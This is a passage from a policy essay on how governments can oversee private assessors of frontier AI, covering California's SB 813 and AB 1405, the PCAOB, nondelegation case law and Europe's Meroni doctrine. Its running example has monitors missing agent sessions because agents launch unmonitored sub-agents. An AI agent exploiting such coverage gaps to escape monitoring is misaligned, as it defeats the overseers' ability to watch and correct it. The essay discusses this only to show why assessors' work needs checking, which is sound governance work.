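Since 2024, almost the opposite has happened. METR, a private nonprofit, has received the deepest access so far, and both Illinois and the FRONTIER Act rely on private assessors. The main exception is the European Commission, which can evaluate models itself.

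Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though Clubic reports that the company admits the parallel is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank can't dismiss its examiner. But American banks have sometimes been able to change regulators. In 2007, the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by fees from the institutions it supervised and had a reputation for leniency. Countrywide nearly failed within a year, and Congress later abolished the office.

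Public examiners differ in strictness. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) studied American banks that state and federal examiners inspected in turn on a fixed schedule. The federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as the state examiners did. A state that hoped to attract AI developers could also have a reason to be lenient, even if its assessors were civil servants whom developers did not pay.

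## Public oversight of private assessors and the limits set by law

Suppose the invented company's assessor mistakenly reports that monitors cover 96% of agent sessions, because it never asked whether agents launch sub-agents. Paying the assessor from a common fund would give it less reason to please the company, but wouldn't reveal its carelessness. Somebody has to check the assessor's work and be able to remove the assessor from the job. A state that wants to give assessors real power also has a legal reason to supervise them, because American and European law both limit what a private body may decide without public oversight.

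### California's two laws

Two California bills on AI assessors became law on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates an official designation for IVOs, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors.

SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designation. An applicant must show it is competent to assess the risks of AI systems, and it proposes its own benchmarks and methods. It may charge developers market rates, but its fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and consider grounds such as conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and poor cybersecurity.

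However, SB 813 doesn't require developers to use an IVO, and it gives no right of access to the IVOs they do hire. An IVO's annual report to the agency and the Legislature covers its methods, governance and funding, but doesn't have to disclose what it found. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

Descriptions of SB 813 from before it was signed can be badly out of date. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves the earlier versions, and an analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) covers the one from June:

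| Version | Public overseer | Private body's task | Legal value for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Attorney general, who designates private bodies for three years at a time | Certify models, and decertify those that fail its requirements | At first a defence against claims for injury or damage, later a presumption of reasonable care |
| June 2026 | A new state commission, which writes the standards | Judge whether systems go well beyond the legal minimum and keep risk at an appropriate level | No special protection |
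| As signed | Government Operations Agency | Assess risks, using methods it proposes | An audit counts as evidence |

The drafts would have let a private body judge whether safety was adequate, and the 2025 versions would also have let it write requirements. The signed law mainly lets a competent assessor advertise that the state has checked its credentials.

AB 1405 restricts auditors more strongly. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. A covered audit examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. California already requires large frontier developers to follow their own frameworks, so an audit of the 95% monitoring rule would probably be covered, but a test of a model's capabilities probably wouldn't.

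Registered auditors can't audit their own work, and they can't assign anyone who worked for the company in the previous 12 months and had a material role in the subject of the audit. They must disclose what they didn't assess and where their access fell short. But the report goes to the company, which has no duty to publish it. The rule on later employment is also weaker than in earlier drafts, which would have made an auditor wait 12 months before taking a job with the company. The final law bars an auditor from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, so the auditor could apply the day after it ends.

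The agency can investigate when someone reports misconduct, and it can remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general. The law doesn't provide for routine inspections, so in the monitoring case, the agency would probably learn of the missing sub-agents only if an engineer at the company or an employee of the assessor complained.

### What California's experts recommended

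On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the agency to speed up both laws and convene a group of experts. One proposal before the group, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*, was to verify companies' safety frameworks under standards that an IVO deemed adequate, which would have let a private body decide how demanding the test was.

The recommendations that Newsom released on 18 November keep that decision with the state. According to the summary in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training and deployment, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Gillian Hadfield was one of the four experts, but the recommendations are more cautious than her own proposal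 for regulatory markets, in which licensed private regulators would write the detailed rules.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports further recommendations that the state license IVOs, revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise, and consider assigning assessors to companies itself. Rif Saurous, a METR employee, had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that they are invited back. The group also suggested funding a public computing programme with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, which seems unwise because it would make each extra week of auditing more expensive.

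These recommendations would fill the largest gap in SB 813, which does not require developers to be assessed, but they are not yet law. The Legislature returns on 7 December, and Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly once he takes office in January.

### Auditing the auditors

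The most developed American model for supervising private assessors is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It registers the accounting firms that audit companies, sets the standards they must follow, inspects their work and punishes them if the work is poor. Inspectors visit the firms with the most listed clients every year and most others at least once every three years. They select audits and read the working papers to check whether the evidence supported the auditor's opinion. Listed companies and brokers pay for the board through compulsory fees.

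The PCAOB concluded that 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. The rate fell to 39% in 2024. Inspectors often pick audits that look risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower, but complaints would have revealed few of these failures. A similar inspector for AI would find in the assessor's file that the assessor had taken the 96% from the company's dashboard, and would ask why it hadn't checked the session logs.

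Assessors can undermine inspections by learning in advance which of their work will be examined. In 2019, the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included using stolen lists of the audits that its regulator, the PCAOB, planned to inspect. KPMG had hired people from the PCAOB who brought the confidential lists with them or obtained them later. The same thing could easily happen in AI assessment because the field is so small.

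The PCAOB is also less independent than its form as a private nonprofit suggests. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its five members, approves its rules and budget, and can change its penalties. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court treated the board as part of the government for constitutional purposes and struck down the rule that protected its members from dismissal without good cause. The SEC removed the chair in 2021, after a change of administration, and the next chair left in July 2025 after the SEC's new chairman asked her to resign. That year, House Republicans also tried to abolish the board and move its work into the SEC. The board remained because the Senate parliamentarian ruled that the measure didn't belong in a budget bill.

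A similar overseer for AI assessors would be exposed to the same politics, but it would still be better than relying on complaints alone. It could start small, since there are only six or so developers and a few inspectors could re-examine a good share of their assessments each year.

Lawsuits are another way to hold an assessor to account, but Kalkar and colleagues report that a federal discussion draft from June 2026 would protect IVOs from suits except for wilful misconduct. Some protection may be justified, because fear of bankruptcy might keep good assessors out of the field. But under that draft, the careless assessor in the monitoring case could lose little more than its licence, so the protection would be reasonable only if somebody regularly inspected its work.

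### A public body must have the last word

The American limit on giving government power to private parties goes back to *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). A 1935 law let large coal producers and miners' representatives agree on wages and hours that then bound every other mine. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because Congress had given power over businesses to private people whose interests might conflict with those of the businesses.

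Congress tried again with a different design, in which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this design in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the private boards were subordinate to the commission. Under the resulting rule, which lawyers call the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may advise and assist a public one, but the public body must keep the authority to decide.

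The Court applied the rule leniently in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers. A private company estimates how much the fund needs each quarter, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimates to set the rate telephone companies must pay. A lower court had objected that the FCC approved the figures without real review. Six justices upheld the scheme because the FCC appoints the private company's directors, approves its budget and makes the final decision. Justice Jackson doubted that there should be a separate doctrine for private bodies.

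This makes it easier for the law to rely on assessors' expertise. An assessor could probably estimate what share of misbehaviour monitors miss, say 30%, and a regulator could base an order on that estimate without repeating the tests.

### Brokers and racehorses

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that supervises American stockbrokers. It writes rules, which the SEC must approve. It can also fine or expel its members, who can appeal to the SEC. Courts have accepted this arrangement for decades. But when FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities under an expedited procedure, a federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that it probably couldn't do so before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Expulsion would have put Alpine out of business before any appeal could succeed. The ruling was preliminary and left FINRA's other powers alone. In June 2025, the Supreme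 Court declined to hear the case.

The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, which Congress recognised in 2020, writes and enforces rules on doping and track safety. At first the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute, even if it disagreed with the policy. An appeals court in New Orleans struck down this arrangement in 2022, and within weeks Congress gave the FTC power to change the Authority's rules. Three appeals courts then accepted the rule-making but disagreed about enforcement. The New Orleans court objected in 2024 that the Authority could search premises, bring charges and impose fines, while the FTC could intervene only at the end. The other two courts thought it was enough that the FTC could write rules to restrain the Authority in advance.

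In June 2025, the Supreme Court set aside all three judgments and told the lower courts to reconsider the cases in light of *Consumers' Research*. The judgments therefore don't settle the law, but they are still a guide to the choices a drafter faces. A law on AI assessors would be fairly safe from legal challenge if it let a regulator rewrite the assessors' rules and rehear their rulings from the start. Letting assessors punish developers before a regulator reviewed the decision would invite a challenge.

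State laws face a slightly different test. Part of the federal doctrine comes from the clause that gives legislative power to Congress, and that clause doesn't bind California or Illinois. But *Carter Coal* also relied on due process, which binds the states too, and state constitutions add their own limits. California's courts mainly ask whether the legislature settled the basic policy and provided safeguards against abuse. Texas is stricter with private bodies. In 1997, its supreme court struck down the powers of a cotton growers' foundation that charged other growers for eradicating the boll weevil. The court considered, among other things, whether a state agency could meaningfully review the foundation's actions and whether the foundation had a financial interest in them.

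### Europe's Meroni doctrine

European law reached a similar position in 1958. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community had let private bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers for scrap metal, and Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged its bill. The Court of Justice ruled that the High Authority could delegate only clearly defined executive powers, whose use it could strictly review against objective criteria. It couldn't delegate wide discretion, because the delegate's choices would then replace those of the responsible institution.

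The Court relaxed this somewhat in 2014, when it let the EU's financial markets agency ban short selling in emergencies. It cited the detailed conditions on the agency's power and the possibility of court review. The agency is a public body, though, so the case is less helpful to a private assessor.

The European Commission can appoint outside experts to measure how often a developer's monitors fail. Letting those experts decide what failure rate is acceptable across the EU would come close to the delegation that the Court of Justice prohibited in *Meroni*.

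Private bodies hold power elsewhere in European product law. A maker of high-risk medical devices can't sell them without a certificate from a "notified body", often a private company that a national authority has designated. The legislature has set the requirements for these devices, and the Commission isn't delegating its own discretion. In one notorious failure, the German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone. The Court of Justice held in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to inspect devices or make unannounced visits, but had to act once it had evidence of a problem. A law on AI assessors should spell out such duties, or an assessor may be entitled to accept what a developer shows it without checking.

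### What a statute could grant, and what a contract could

Applied to the five powers, these cases suggest roughly the following division in the United States:

| Power | What a statute could probably give a private assessor | What a public body should keep | What a developer could grant by contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect and publish | Access, and freedom to report | Compelling a developer that refuses entry | Access as deep as its own staff's |
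| Apply rules | An opinion on whether the developer complied | Fresh review of any ruling that binds the developer | A final ruling |
| Elaborate rules | Drafts and proposals | Adopting and amending the rules | A reading that binds the company in later periods |
| Judge adequacy | An assessment that triggers or informs a public decision | Deciding whether the developer may proceed | A promise to stop if the assessor finds the risk too high |
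| Sanction | Withdrawal of its certificate, with an appeal | Fines, and review before a penalty does lasting damage | An agreed payment or a temporary veto |

The law limits even inspection. If a statute authorised an assessor to enter a developer's offices without the developer's consent, courts would probably treat the visit as a government search. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that Los Angeles had to give hotel owners a chance to contest a demand for their guest records before penalising them for refusing. A developer would probably be entitled to a similar chance to contest a demand for access. Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitration authority whose decisions on access would be "final and legally binding". That authority would therefore be less open to legal challenge if it were a public body or if its decisions could be appealed to a court.

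Most current laws and bills, including the Illinois Act and the FRONTIER Act, are well within these limits because they leave the binding decisions to public bodies. Ball's voluntary scheme is harder to classify because a private body could end a developer's legal protection by withdrawing its certificate. The scheme would be easier to defend if the developer could appeal to Ball's government commission before the protection ended.

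A veto over training runs would be the legally riskiest power to give a private assessor. The ruling in *Alpine* depended on the threat that a firm would close before anyone could review the decision against it, and a three-day pause wouldn't close OpenAI. A statute might therefore survive if it let an assessor stop a run for 72 hours, with the stop lapsing unless a regulator extended it. The Fifth Circuit's reasoning in the horseracing case counts against this, since a private body would still be using the force of law before any official had agreed.

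A developer can give an assessor more power by contract than a statute can, because the developer is giving away its own authority and not the state's. Anthropic decides when to train and release its models, and it could promise to let METR decide instead, much as Meta lets its Oversight Board overrule it on individual posts. The constitutional rules restrain governments and mostly don't apply to promises that a company freely makes. American courts also enforce most private arbitration awards without reviewing whether the arbitrator got the law right, so a ruling on what "session" means could be more final under a contract than under a statute.

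Assessment by consent also has some practical advantages. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a legal requirement, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes.

But the parties can rewrite a contract or let it expire, and if the developer breaks it, a court may award money instead of ordering the company to stop. Corporate law is another obstacle. Delaware law generally leaves management to a company's directors, and in 2024 a Delaware court struck down an agreement that gave an investment bank's founder a veto over many of the board's decisions. The state then changed its law to allow such agreements with shareholders, but METR is not a shareholder. A veto that covers a short list of actions and lasts a few days would be easier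 to defend than one over the company's whole strategy.

Antitrust law matters if several developers sign, because rivals who agree that one assessor may delay all their releases are agreeing to restrict output, even if safety is the reason. The assessor could be liable as well. In 1982, the Supreme Court held an engineering society liable under antitrust law after volunteers with ties to one manufacturer used its safety code to suggest that a competitor's boiler device was dangerous. The society had no part in the plan, but it had let the volunteers interpret the code in its name. An AI assessor could face a similar claim if it let one developer's former staff interpret a rule against another developer.

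A legislature might try to get around the limits by requiring every developer to sign a contract that gives its assessor a veto. The developer's consent would then be a formality, and a court would probably ask, as it does about a statute, which public body can overrule the assessor and how soon.
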